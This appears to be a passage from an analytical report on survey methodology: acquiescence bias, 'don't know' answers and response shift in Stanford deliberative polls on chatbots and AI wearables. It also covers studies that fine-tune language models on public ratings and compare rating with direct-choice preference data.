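On the six restrictions, the average rating is 6.62 in Brazil, 6.59 in Germany, 6.48 in Spain and 6.82 in the United States. Brazil's higher overall average comes entirely from the other 28 proposals, where it averages 6.45 and the other countries average between 5.6 and 5.7. If an analyst centred the ratings on the six restrictions instead of all 34 proposals, Brazil would again be the most permissive country on romantic use, at −1.99, followed by Spain at −2.37.

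A general habit of giving high ratings should raise the ratings of restrictions too, so this is some evidence against acquiescence. But a real dislike of restrictions could offset the habit. Suppose acquiescence adds 0.4 points to every Brazilian rating, and Brazilians' opinions add another 0.4 to the 28 other proposals and subtract 0.4 from the six restrictions. Brazil would then lead by 0.8 points on the 28 proposals and have no lead on the six restrictions, which is close to the actual results.

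### Supporting two opposed proposals

Personalizing responses from online activity is nearly the opposite of giving standardized responses that ignore user data. If the two were exact opposites, adding a person's two ratings would cancel out their opinion. Let $u$ be how strongly someone favors personalization and $a$ be how much their rating habits raise every rating. With a stretch of 1, the ratings are $5+a+u$ and $5+a-u$, which sum to $10+2a$, so a sum well above 10 would indicate acquiescence.

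Before deliberation, the sum was 13.17 in Brazil and 9.86 in Germany. The gap persisted after deliberation, when the sums were 13.61 and 10.09. The control groups, which did not deliberate, had a smaller but still clear gap in the first survey, with sums of 13.41 in Brazil and 11.21 in Germany.

The percentages show that some people supported both proposals. Before deliberation, 69.6% of Brazilian participants favoured personalization and 51.0% favoured standardized responses. These add up to 120.6%, so at least 20.6% favoured both. The same calculation gives at least 9.2% in Spain and 5.6% in the United States. In Germany the percentages add up to only 82.0%, so possibly nobody favoured both.

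Taken literally, the sums imply that rating habits raise Brazilian ratings by 1.7 points more than they raise German ratings. Brazil's overall average is only 0.69 points higher than Germany's, so correcting for these habits would make Brazilians about one point less supportive than Germans of the average proposal. Other pairs of roughly opposed proposals give quite different estimates.

| Pair of proposals | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Implied offset, Brazil minus Germany |
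|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalize from online activity; prioritize standardized responses | 13.17 | 9.86 | 11.86 | 11.83 | 1.66 |
| Allow offensive responses if users are informed; be inoffensive by default | 13.48 | 11.69 | 12.55 | 12.23 | 0.90 |
| Allow romantic use by informed users; limit chatbots to friendly companionship | 12.34 | 12.00 | 11.46 | 11.90 | 0.17 |

Brazil has the highest sum on all three pairs, as we would expect from acquiescence. But if Brazilians had a fixed offset relative to Germans, the estimates in the last column would be about equal, and the first is nearly ten times the third.

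This is probably because the proposals in each pair are partly compatible. A chatbot could give standardized responses by default and personalize them for people who want that, or stay inoffensive until it has warned the user. People can also reject both proposals in a pair without contradicting themselves. On the first pair, nearly all of the gap between Brazil and Germany comes from personalization, which Germans rated 2.97 points lower than Brazilians did, while they rated standardized responses only 0.34 points lower. Germans may have objected mainly to the lack of consent, since their rating rose from 4.04 to 5.81 when the proposal specified that the chatbot would have the user's permission. Someone who wants personalized answers only with permission could rate both proposals in the first pair low without having a habit of disagreeing.

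### Eight statements on which Brazilians agreed less

The same survey contains evidence against acquiescence. Chang and colleagues also asked participants whether they agreed with eight statements about AI. Before deliberation, Brazil had the smallest percentage of the four countries agreeing with five of them.

| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation by chatbots saves many companies time and resources | 51.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 70.9% |
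| Chatbots may misinterpret questions or answer incorrectly | 52.0% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 73.7% |
| Chatbots need personal information, which raises privacy concerns | 63.9% | 59.1% | 66.2% | 70.5% |
| Students will lose their ability to think critically | 59.9% | 60.8% | 69.2% | 63.0% |
| Chatbots replicate biases in their training data | 47.7% | 56.2% | 52.6% | 57.3% |
| Chatbots boost human creativity | 66.7% | 52.9% | 53.8% | 55.0% |
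| Chatbots increase the spread of fake news | 40.8% | 57.1% | 44.3% | 49.9% |
| People will feel less lonely with chatbots | 48.4% | 31.3% | 43.6% | 39.9% |

The average across the eight statements is 53.8% in Brazil, 58.2% in Germany, 58.7% in Spain and 60.0% in the United States. If Brazilians tended to agree with whatever they read, their average should be the highest.

Much of the pattern is consistent with Brazilians really liking AI. They agreed with the five statements critical of chatbots 52.9% of the time on average, compared with about 60% or more in the other countries. They also agreed more often than people in the other countries that chatbots help creativity and reduce loneliness. But liking AI does not explain why they were about 20 percentage points less likely to agree that chatbots save companies time and resources.

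Differences in knowledge may be part of the explanation, because several of the statements are factual claims. Brazilians gave the fewest correct answers on three of the survey's five knowledge questions. Only 25.3% knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, compared with 39.5% in Germany. Someone who knows little about how chatbots work has less reason to agree that they copy biases from their training data, but can still have an opinion on whether chatbots should be allowed to tell offensive jokes.

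The answer format could also matter, and Chang and colleagues do not describe it. Participants may have answered yes or no, used a scale that the researchers later divided into agreement and disagreement, or ticked the statements they agreed with. Someone who loses interest halfway through a list of boxes may leave the rest unticked, which lowers measured agreement, but on a scale the same person might give every statement a 7. Acquiescence barely carried over between question formats in the study by Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, so Brazilians could tend to give high ratings from 0 to 10 without tending to agree with statements on the list.

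### What centring by country would assume

Subtracting each country's average would be correct if people in all four countries found these 34 proposals equally good on average, so that Brazil's lead came entirely from how people use the scale. Nothing in the published results supports that assumption, and Brazilians' greater use of chatbots is a reason to doubt it. Leaving the ratings unchanged assumes instead that people in all four countries have the same offset, and the sums of ratings for opposed proposals are a reason to doubt this.

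The country means cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth. Individual answers would help more, because if acquiescence is common in Brazil, the same people should give high ratings to many unrelated proposals and to both proposals in opposed pairs.

Comparing the gap between two ratings across countries requires neither assumption, because each country's offset cancels out. For example, two proposals were about using a chatbot's help in romantic relationships with other people. Germans rated this 3.16 if the other person doesn't know about the AI and 6.63 if it is allowed only when the other person knows. The gap is 3.47 in Germany, 3.14 in Spain, 2.22 in the United States and 1.82 in Brazil. Disclosure therefore seems to matter most to Germans and least to Brazilians, unless the difference comes from how widely people in each country spread their ratings.

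A separate question supports this. It asked participants to place themselves on a scale between the two proposals, where higher numbers favored requiring disclosure. Germany again had the highest average (7.69) and Brazil the lowest (6.72). Acquiescence can hardly explain Brazil's low average, since participants could not agree with both proposals. A preference for high numbers would have raised Brazil's average.

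### Nine countries from three different years

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab later combined results from the 2023 forum and two others in a table on whether AI has a positive impact on people's lives. The percentages are based on three questions about everyday life, the work environment and personal life. The forums covered chatbots in 2023, AI agents in 2024, and AI wearables such as smart glasses in November 2025. The table appears in separate reports on the 2025 forum for the United States and India. The version below combines the tables from both reports, orders the rows by the answers before deliberation and adds each forum's topic.

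| Country | Year | Topic of the forum | AI has a positive impact, before deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2025 | AI wearables | 77.7% |
| Brazil | 2023 | Chatbots | 77.6% |
| Nigeria | 2024 | AI agents | 77.2% |
| Turkey | 2024 | AI agents | 76.0% |
| Saudi Arabia | 2024 | AI agents | 75.5% |
| India | 2024 | AI agents | 71.3% |
| Spain | 2023 | Chatbots | 65.8% |
| South Africa | 2024 | AI agents | 62.7% |
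| Germany | 2023 | Chatbots | 56.4% |
| United States | 2023 | Chatbots | 49.8% |
| United States | 2025 | AI wearables | 38.2% |

The two countries that appear twice show how much the results depend on the forum. The American figure fell by 11.6 points between 2023 and 2025, while the Indian figure rose by 6.4 points in one year. India ranks fifth of the nine countries with its 2024 figure and first with its 2025 figure. Brazil, Nigeria, Turkey and Saudi Arabia differ by at most 2.1 points, so their order could easily come from the year, the topic or chance. The United States ranks last with either figure, so its position is more certain, although differences in how people use the rating scale could still contribute to it.

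The discussion of the table also contains an error. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that the American figure after deliberation fell by 9.7 points, from 54.4% in 2023 to 47.2% in 2025, but those figures differ by 7.2 points. In the same sentence, the lab mistakenly calls the 2025 event the Industry-Wide Forum. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes that separate forum, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in the same month. A fall of 9.7 points would require a 2025 figure of 44.7%, which may have come from the other forum.

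Participants in the 2025 forum on wearables also separately rated five rival answers to the question of who should decide how people use AI glasses in public. The Indian figures come from the edition by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), and all are from before deliberation.

| Who should decide | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 7.42 | 6.76 |
| Governments | 6.53 | 4.05 |
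| The AI assistant on the glasses | 6.19 | 3.02 |
| Companies | 5.93 | 3.06 |
| Nobody, as there should be no rules | 4.91 | 4.24 |

Indian participants gave all five answers higher ratings than Americans did. On average, Indian participants favoured 3.0 of the five and Americans 1.7. At least 7% of Indian participants favoured both letting governments decide and having no rules, which are hard to reconcile. This looks more like acquiescence than anything in the Brazilian ratings does, although people might reasonably want governments, companies and users to share some decisions. Outside these five answers, Americans gave a slightly higher rating to users controlling when the glasses process their surroundings, at 7.95 compared with 7.82.

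In the raw ratings, Indians appear keener than Americans to let people decide for themselves. Centring on the five answers reverses this, giving 1.22 for India and 2.54 for the United States. Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* avoids the problem by comparing priorities within each country. It reports that Americans consistently favoured individual choice in public and private settings, while Indians slightly preferred governments to set the rules in public.

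## Ratings before and after deliberation in the Stanford polls on AI

The comparisons between countries in the Stanford polls mostly used ratings that people gave before deliberating. Someone who wants a single preference from the poll could use the first rating, the one given after the discussions and sessions with experts, or the change between them. The change is a poor choice because it doesn't show whether people approve. Chang and colleagues report that German participants in the 2023 forum raised their rating of romantic use of chatbots from 3.77 to 4.31 on the scale from 0 to 10, so they moved towards approval but on average still opposed it. The change can still help in judging which of the two ratings to trust more.

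### When "don't know" becomes a rating

In the November 2025 forum on AI wearables, 319 Americans rated the proposal that AI glasses should work out what to capture but ask the wearer for permission first. The average rating hardly changed, from 5.57 to 5.61, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that support rose from 41.3% to 46.0% and opposition from 29.4% to 32.9%.

Support and opposition could both rise because "don't know", a category that includes missing answers, fell from 14.9% to 4.4%. The percentages are shares of all participants, so people who moved from "don't know" to a rating added to the share supporting, opposing or in the middle. Among those who gave a rating, support was 48.5% before deliberation and 48.1% after, and opposition was 34.5% before and 34.4% after. The simplest explanation is that people who already had a view kept it, while those who newly gave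 a rating split in roughly the same way as everyone else. "Don't know" answers have no number and presumably don't enter the average, so in that case an average of 5.9 among the new raters would be enough to produce the new mean. The totals can't rule out that many people switched sides in both directions.

The same calculation changes the results for other proposals in the American forum.

| Proposal | "Don't know" | Support, all participants | Support, those who gave a rating |
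|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses ask permission before capturing | 14.9% → 4.4% | 41.3% → 46.0% | 48.5% → 48.1% |
| Glasses capture only when the user directs it | 10.0% → 1.9% | 72.5% → 85.5% | 80.6% → 87.2% |
| People decide for themselves in public | 10.7% → 1.7% | 59.2% → 67.9% | 66.3% → 69.1% |
| Governments decide about use in public | 10.6% → 3.2% | 31.6% → 38.9% | 35.3% → 40.2% |
| Glasses always process and decide what to capture | 13.3% → 3.9% | 18.2% → 16.0% | 21.0% → 16.6% |

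About half of the 13-point gain for user control disappears, and so does most of the gain for letting people decide for themselves.

Changes in "don't know" answers also distort comparisons between countries. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports similar increases in support for asking for permission, 6.1 points in India and 4.7 in the United States. But few Indians answered "don't know" either before deliberation (3.1%) or after it (1.3%). Among people who gave a rating, support rose by 4.8 points in India and fell by 0.4 in the United States.

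These adjusted shares still compare two slightly different sets of people. It would be better to compare only those who rated a proposal both times and report the newcomers separately, which requires each person's answers. Scoring "don't know" as 5, the middle of the scale, would distort the comparison further. On user control, it would increase the gain in the American average from 0.64 to 0.87, because newcomers would appear to have moved up from a middle position they never took.

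Deliberation also changes how many people's ratings can be turned into comparisons. Suppose an analyst records whether each American gave a higher rating to the proposal about asking permission or the one about leaving control to the user. Anyone who answered "don't know" to either provides no comparison. From the published percentages, between 75% and 85% of participants could provide one before deliberation, and between 94% and 96% could afterwards. In Bradley–Terry-style training, a preference formed over a weekend would count as much as one held for years. Counting "don't know" as a tie would keep everyone in the data, but it would treat someone who has no idea the same as someone who finds the two proposals equally good.

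### Three explanations for one change in score

Even the same person's ratings before and after deliberation may not mean the same thing. Suppose Ben rates "governments should decide how people can use AI glasses in public" at 4 before the forum and 6 after. He may have changed his opinion. He may have recalibrated the scale, for example because he has since heard much worse proposals and now gives a 6 to something he still finds mediocre. Or he may have reinterpreted the question, if he first imagined governments banning glasses and now imagines them requiring a recording light. The last two are forms of response shift, a change in how a person understands or uses a scale between two measurements.

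In the earlier model, where a score is offset plus stretch times evaluation, Ben's two ratings without noise are

$$x_1 = a_1 + b_1u_1, \qquad x_2 = a_2 + b_2u_2$$

A change of opinion alters $u$, while a recalibrated scale alters $a$ or $b$. If Ben has redefined the question, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are evaluations of different things, so their difference has no clear meaning. Response shift can also hide a change of opinion. If Ben comes to like the proposal more but becomes a stricter rater, both ratings may be 5. The flat American average on asking for permission therefore doesn't prove that opinions stayed the same.

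Some redefinition is likely in polls on unfamiliar technology. The share of participants who could pick out an accurate description of AI wearables rose from 46.1% before the American forum to 60.3% afterwards. The discussions also raised uses that people may not have thought of, such as glasses that interpret the surroundings for someone with a disability. A person who has just heard that example may understand the phrase "always processing my environment" differently.

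### Testing for response shift

One test is to ask people afterwards to re-rate their earlier view, which researchers call a then-test or retrospective pretest. Ben would answer the question "How would you now rate the opinion you had before the forum?" If he remembers that opinion and uses his new scale for it, the answer is $x_r = a_2 + b_2u_1$. Then

$$x_2 - x_r = b_2(u_2-u_1), \qquad x_r - x_1 = (a_2-a_1) + (b_2-b_1)u_1$$

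The first difference is the change in opinion, and the second is recalibration. If Ben gives his old view a 5, one of his two points comes from the change in opinion and the other from recalibration.

The test depends heavily on memory. People who forget what they used to think may assume they always thought as they do now, and the test will then wrongly count all of the change as recalibration. Others may exaggerate how much their views changed because they want the weekend to have been worthwhile, and 87% of the Americans rated the event as valuable. The test is also of little use for detecting redefinition, since Ben could be re-rating his old view of either the old question or the new one.

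Researchers can instead have people rate the same anchoring vignettes in both surveys. A pair of glasses that secretly streams a stranger's medical appointment should be about as unacceptable after deliberation as before, so if its rating rises, people have probably become more generous in their ratings. It is hard, though, to find cases that the discussion won't change people's minds about. A third option is to test measurement invariance between the two surveys instead of between two countries. Changed loadings or intercepts would suggest that some questions have changed meaning, but a uniform rise in everyone's offset would pass the test, as it does between countries. The American report on the wearables forum gives no results from any of these tests.

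### What z-scoring each survey removes

An analyst worried about response shift might z-score each person's answers separately before and after deliberation. Suppose Ana rates four proposals 3, 5, 6 and 8 before deliberation and 4, 6, 7 and 9 after. Her mean rises by 1 and her standard deviation stays the same, so the two sets of z-scores are identical. Removing the change is correct if she only became more generous in using the scale, but wrong if the forum made her like all four proposals more.

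In the Indian wearables ratings, the average across the five rival answers to who should decide how people use AI glasses in public fell from 6.19 to 5.77 after deliberation. The last column shows the changes after subtracting each survey's own average from its ratings, which is the first step of z-scoring.

| Who should decide, India | Before | After | Raw change | Change after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
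| People themselves | 7.42 | 6.91 | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| Companies | 5.93 | 5.70 | −0.23 | +0.20 |
| Governments | 6.53 | 7.05 | +0.52 | +0.95 |
| The AI assistant | 6.19 | 5.07 | −1.12 | −0.69 |
| Nobody, as there should be no rules | 4.91 | 4.12 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Support for companies fell somewhat in the raw ratings but rises after centring, and the drop in support for people deciding for themselves nearly disappears. Centring would be right if ratings fell generally because participants became less inclined to agree with whatever they were asked, which the high Indian ratings before deliberation make plausible. But learning about the risks could also have lowered support for several of the options.

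An analyst can keep a general shift in a person's ratings by computing one mean and one standard deviation, $s_i$, for that person from both surveys together. The change in a rating is then $(x_2-x_1)/s_i$, which preserves Ana's shift. Dividing by $s_i$ makes changes more comparable between people who spread their ratings differently, but the result still combines any change in how a person uses the scale with any change in opinion.

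### Control groups and the German baseline

In the 2023 forum, 1,108 people in control groups answered both surveys without deliberating. Their answers show how ratings change when people merely read the news and see the questions a second time. Difference-in-differences subtracts that change:

$$D = (P_2-P_1)-(C_2-C_1)$$

Here $P$ is the participants' average and $C$ is the control group's. A change in how people use the scale cancels out if it affects both groups equally, but not if the deliberation caused it.

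Chang and colleagues ran 144 tests across the four countries and found 30 statistically significant effects, while chance would produce about seven. They attribute these effects to the forum. This assumes that participants' ratings would otherwise have changed as much as the control group's, and there is reason to doubt that in Germany. The two German groups already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before deliberation, compared with about two expected by chance and one to three in the other countries. One possible reason is that the German participants were a more selective group, since 40% of those invited attended a weekend event, while 81% of the control group completed a second questionnaire.

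Five of the eight significant German effects are on proposals where the groups differed at the start, and all five are in the direction that would close that gap. The largest one concerns whether chatbots should take information mainly from the user's national organizations.

| Germany | Participants | Control group | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use mainly national sources | 5.32 → 5.80 | 6.02 → 5.49 | +1.01 |
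| Use a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person | 3.16 → 3.04 | 3.88 → 3.31 | +0.45 |

More than half of the first effect comes from the drop in the control group's rating. In the second row, participants became slightly less supportive, but the calculated effect is positive because the control group's rating fell further.

An alternative is to adjust for the first rating. If people who start one point higher tend to end up $\beta$ points higher, the estimated effect is the final gap minus $\beta$ times the initial gap. For the relationship question, that is $-0.27+0.72\beta$. Difference-in-differences sets $\beta$ to 1, which gives +0.45. Comparing only the final ratings sets $\beta$ to 0, which gives −0.27. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the effect is −0.05. The published averages aren't enough to estimate $\beta$, so even the direction of this effect is uncertain. For national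 sources, the effect is positive for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, ranging from 0.31 to 1.01.

Random noise in the first survey would also make the groups converge, although probably not by this much. If one person's rating typically varies by two points from week to week, the average rating of 236 people varies by only about 0.13.

The forum's most convincing result, which doesn't depend on the German groups, is that participants in all four countries became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without informing the user. The effect was −1.15 in Brazil, −0.60 in the United States, −0.49 in Spain and −0.46 in Germany, where it was not significant. The Brazilian participants had started below the control group and moved further away from it, so their result cannot come from an initial gap closing. But ratings rose in every country for using past conversations if users know about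 it and can delete their history. A change in offset would move both ratings in the same direction. A wider stretch could push them apart, but it would widen other gaps in the same proportion. In the United States, the gap between the two proposals grew from 1.87 to 3.35, while the gap between personalization with and without permission grew only from 1.40 to 1.71. Opinions about consent therefore probably changed, or people came to understand better what using past conversations involves.

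For the wearables forum, the American report compares the control group with participants only at the start, so it does not show how much of the rise of nine percentage points in the share who see AI as having a positive impact would have happened anyway. Small control groups also make effects harder to detect. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll from October 2025 with 52 participants and 67 controls in Colorado. If individual changes have a standard deviation of three points, an effect there would have to exceed about 1.1 points to be distinguished from zero.

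### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents

Stanford held the Industry-Wide Forum in the United States and India with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the main findings in words. Participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They preferred agents tailored to their culture over standardized agents, and wanted the tailoring to be based on what users tell the agent instead of guesses from their location or language.

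These findings compare options, so a general habit of giving high ratings probably didn't produce them. But the summary omits the size of the preferences, the number of "don't know" answers and how the ratings changed. The finding that people became more open to high-risk uses with safeguards may not come from ratings, since the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes it as something participants indicated "in deliberation".

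### Comparing chatbot conversations with deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used deliberative polls as a standard for judging how language models influence people. In the study, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals, chatted with one of six models from 2025 and rated the proposals again. The 65 proposals came from four American polls, with more than half from the 2023 Meta forum. Three-quarters of the participants were assigned to discuss the policy topic they had rated, in conversations that lasted ten minutes on average. The others talked about travel, as a control for the effects of rating twice and of using a chatbot.

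Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the policy conversations. The association was significant for the proposals on AI (p = 0.01) and on American politics (p = 0.02), but not among people who had talked about travel. Answering the same questions twice is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, although to be sure, Hewitt and colleagues would need to test whether the association differs between the policy and travel conversations.

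This doesn't rule out response shift. People could learn what a "standardized response" is from either ten minutes with a chatbot or a weekend with experts, and their ratings could then move together because their understanding of the question had changed in the same way. The correlation across proposals would also be the same if the chatbots had raised every rating by an extra half point, because correlation, like z-scoring each survey, ignores any shift common to all proposals.

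The standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the policy conversations, although this rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with users more than other people do. Standardizing ratings across people in each survey would erase the changes in overall spread. Hewitt and colleagues also advise against training models to match the shifts in the polls, because a model could produce the same shifts by worse means, or could give people better information than the deliberation did.

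### Has anyone trained a model on these ratings?

There appears to be no public evidence that a developer has trained a model on ratings from a deliberative poll. Broxmeyer (2024) announced the results of the 2023 forum for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* and described the forum's subject as principles that "can be reflected" in chatbots. Meta's example of a forum influencing its products is a tool that automatically mutes speech in virtual worlds, which followed an earlier forum on bullying. The Living Library's *big tech driven deliberative projects* announces a paper by Malkin and Alnemr on deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned, but commissioning a project does not show that a company trained a model on its ratings.

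The closest research uses data other than the Stanford polls. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) borrows the idea of a representative panel from citizens' assemblies and applies it to PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings from people who had not deliberated. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trains models to predict how groups answer ordinary opinion surveys, not to behave as those groups would like.

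Ratings of proposals would also need another step before they could be used to train a reward model. A reward model scores particular answers, whereas a proposal such as "Chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default" is a rule. Someone would have to decide which of two answers follows the rule better, and what to do when two popular rules conflict.

### Are the later ratings better data?

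The best argument for the later ratings is that people know more about what they are rating. Many Americans in the wearables forum first rated AI glasses when they could not identify a description of them. Participants also hear counterarguments during deliberation, so Chang and colleagues treat even unchanged opinions as considered judgments. More people give a rating after deliberation, so the results depend less on those who were confident from the start.

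But the learning was uneven. The share of the American participants who could say what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4% after deliberation. The organizers also choose what people learn, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no selection of briefing material is free of bias. Bias is a greater concern when the company paying for the poll sells the product under discussion. A fifth of the American participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

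The later ratings also come from people who no longer resemble most users, so a company deciding whether to launch always-on glasses next month would learn more about how customers will react from the first ratings. For a lasting rule on recording strangers, the later ratings are usually better evidence of what people would want if they understood the choice. Neither set is safe for ranking countries, because deliberation changes how people use the scale and how often they answer "don't know" by different amounts in different countries. A developer who trains on the later ratings should at least keep the earlier ones and the "don't know" answers, since without them nobody can check which preferences existed before deliberation.

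## A US–German experiment on scale format and model training

Researchers have also trained models on public ratings collected outside deliberative polls. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used them to fine-tune (further train) seven existing language models. They varied the number of answer categories and how they combined people's ratings, to see how much each choice changed the models.

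Each participant rated five AI responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, on five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This gave 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. A model without safety filters generated the responses to prompts related to gender. To vary the responses, the researchers gave the model either no instruction or one of four, such as answering as a Republican voter or as an empathetic person. On average, 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and in about 85% of cases they did not all choose the same category.

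### From ratings to training pairs

Ali and colleagues mostly used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each prompt $x$, it takes an accepted response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ and minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y^+)-s(y^-)\big), \qquad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the starting model. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $s$ in place of the reward. Training makes the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one, and again uses only the order of the two ratings.

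The better-rated response in each pair became the accepted one, which for toxicity presumably means the one people found less toxic. The paper doesn't say how it treated ties or whether one person had to rate both responses. But few participants can have rated two responses to the same prompt. Each participant rated five responses, which form ten possible pairs, so there are 10,950 pairs across all participants. If every prompt appeared in all five versions, the chance that two randomly drawn responses share a prompt is 4 in 1,760. That would leave only about 25 pairs with a shared prompt, far too few for training.

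Nearly all the training pairs therefore probably combined ratings from different people, so the raters' offsets did not cancel out. These offsets add noise, but they should not systematically favour any kind of response, because participants received responses at random.

### Five categories, three or two

The table shows how much training on each version of the toxicity ratings reduced the toxicity of the models' responses. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses from 0 to 1, and the results are pooled across the seven models.

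| Version of the ratings | Labels used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Five categories, all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Three categories, all ratings | 5,475 | −0.225 |
| Two categories, neutral answers dropped | Fewer than 5,475 | −0.198 |
| Five categories, average per response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Five categories, majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Five categories, one random rating per response | 1,761 | −0.146 |
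| Five categories, unanimous responses only | About 260 | −0.039 |

The reduction was about 22% greater with five categories than with two (p = 0.014). The 95% interval for the difference of 0.044, inferred from the p-value, is roughly 0.01 to 0.08, so the true advantage could be anywhere from about 5% to 40%. This range leaves out the uncertainty from relying on a single sample of raters. Ali and colleagues describe the advantage of five categories over three as marginal.

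All participants used the same five categories, so these results don't show that people give better ratings on a longer scale. Ali and colleagues made the shorter scales afterwards by merging "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree". They acknowledge that this may not preserve what people meant, and recommend collecting ratings on each scale directly. If participants had been given only two categories, they would have had to take a side on the responses they rated neutral.

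Merging categories also reduces the number of training pairs. Suppose that all five categories are equally common, the two ratings being compared are independent, and ties produce no pair. The two ratings then differ 80% of the time with five categories and 64% of the time with three. With two categories and neutral answers dropped, they fall on opposite sides 32% of the time, so the two-category version would have 40% as many pairs as the five-category version.

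The amount of data mattered in this experiment. Keeping only one random rating per response, still with five categories, shrank the reduction from 0.242 to 0.146. That loss is more than twice the difference between five categories and two, so fewer pairs could explain the whole effect of the shorter scale. A fairer test would use the same number of pairs for each version and randomly assign people to scales.

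The extra pairs in the five-category version are also the most vulnerable to response style. If Ana strongly disagrees that one response is toxic and Ben disagrees that another is, the pair may reflect only Ana's tendency to choose the ends of the scale.

### Keeping all ratings or taking a majority vote

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues describe this advantage as consistent but don't report a p-value. If this comparison is as uncertain as the one between five-category and two-category scales, the advantage is between about 30% and 75%.

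They conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But averaging also removes disagreement, yet achieved 95% of the reduction with about a third as many labels. A simpler explanation is that majority voting works poorly with three raters and five categories. If three people answer 1, 2 and 5, no category wins, so the procedure picks one of the answers at random. The average, rounded to 3, uses all three answers. This would explain why majority voting did little better than one random rating. Keeping only unanimous responses did worst, but it left very little data.

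All these results depend on GPT-4o-mini's toxicity scores. Two experts checked 50 responses, and their agreement with the automated scores on toxicity and emotional awareness averaged 85%. A greater reduction means that GPT-4o-mini scored a model's responses as less toxic, which isn't necessarily what the participants wanted.

Ali and colleagues also converted the ratings to numbers and trained on them with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). They gave the five toxicity categories rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the steps around neutral larger than those at the ends. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020, compared with 0.159 for DPO. The two methods differ in too many other ways to attribute the smaller reduction to the numerical rewards.

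### No clear difference between Germany and the United States

The study found no statistically significant difference between the countries on any of the five qualities. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means Germans were less inclined than Americans to agree that a response had the quality, after adjusting for gender, age, politics and ethnicity.

| Quality | Odds ratio, Germany against United States | p |
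|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Helpfulness | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Stereotypical bias | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.08 | 0.33 |

This doesn't show that the countries are equal. The 95% interval for toxicity runs from about 0.80 to 1.08, which includes 0.82, the odds ratio between men and women that Ali and colleagues present as a main finding. They also merged the ratings into three categories for this analysis, which would have hidden a difference in extreme responding. The German participants read translated questions and responses, and differences in wording could have hidden or created a gap.

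The researchers trained separate models on ratings from different genders, political groups and ethnic groups, but not from different countries. The study therefore can't show whether German and American ratings would produce different models.

Conservatives rated responses higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, but the models trained on conservatives' ratings scored 0.049 lower on it than those trained on liberals' ratings. A general habit of giving high ratings can't cause this directly, because each model learned only from comparisons within one group. It might cause it indirectly if a group's ratings bunch near the top of the scale, because more ratings would tie, leaving fewer pairs to train on.

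### Asking people to rate or to choose

A developer could avoid converting ratings into pairs by asking people to choose between two responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found that the two methods often give different results. They compared ratings from 1 to 7 with independently collected choices, which allowed "equal", for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot.

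| | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods favour the same response | 27.3% |
| Both methods give a tie | 13.3% |
| Ratings tie, direct choice favours one response | 27.5% |
| Ratings favour one response, direct choice is a tie | 17.5% |
| The methods favour opposite responses | 14.2% |

The two methods matched on only 40.6% of pairs. Unrelated methods that produced ties equally often would have matched on about 33%. However, most mismatches involved a tie, and when both methods favoured a response, they favoured the same one about two-thirds of the time.

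People also disagree when they all use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's direct choices with the majority choice of three others, counting half a match when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and direct choices. The two comparisons don't use exactly the same kinds of labels, but the similar figures suggest that much of the apparent inconsistency between the methods is ordinary disagreement between people.

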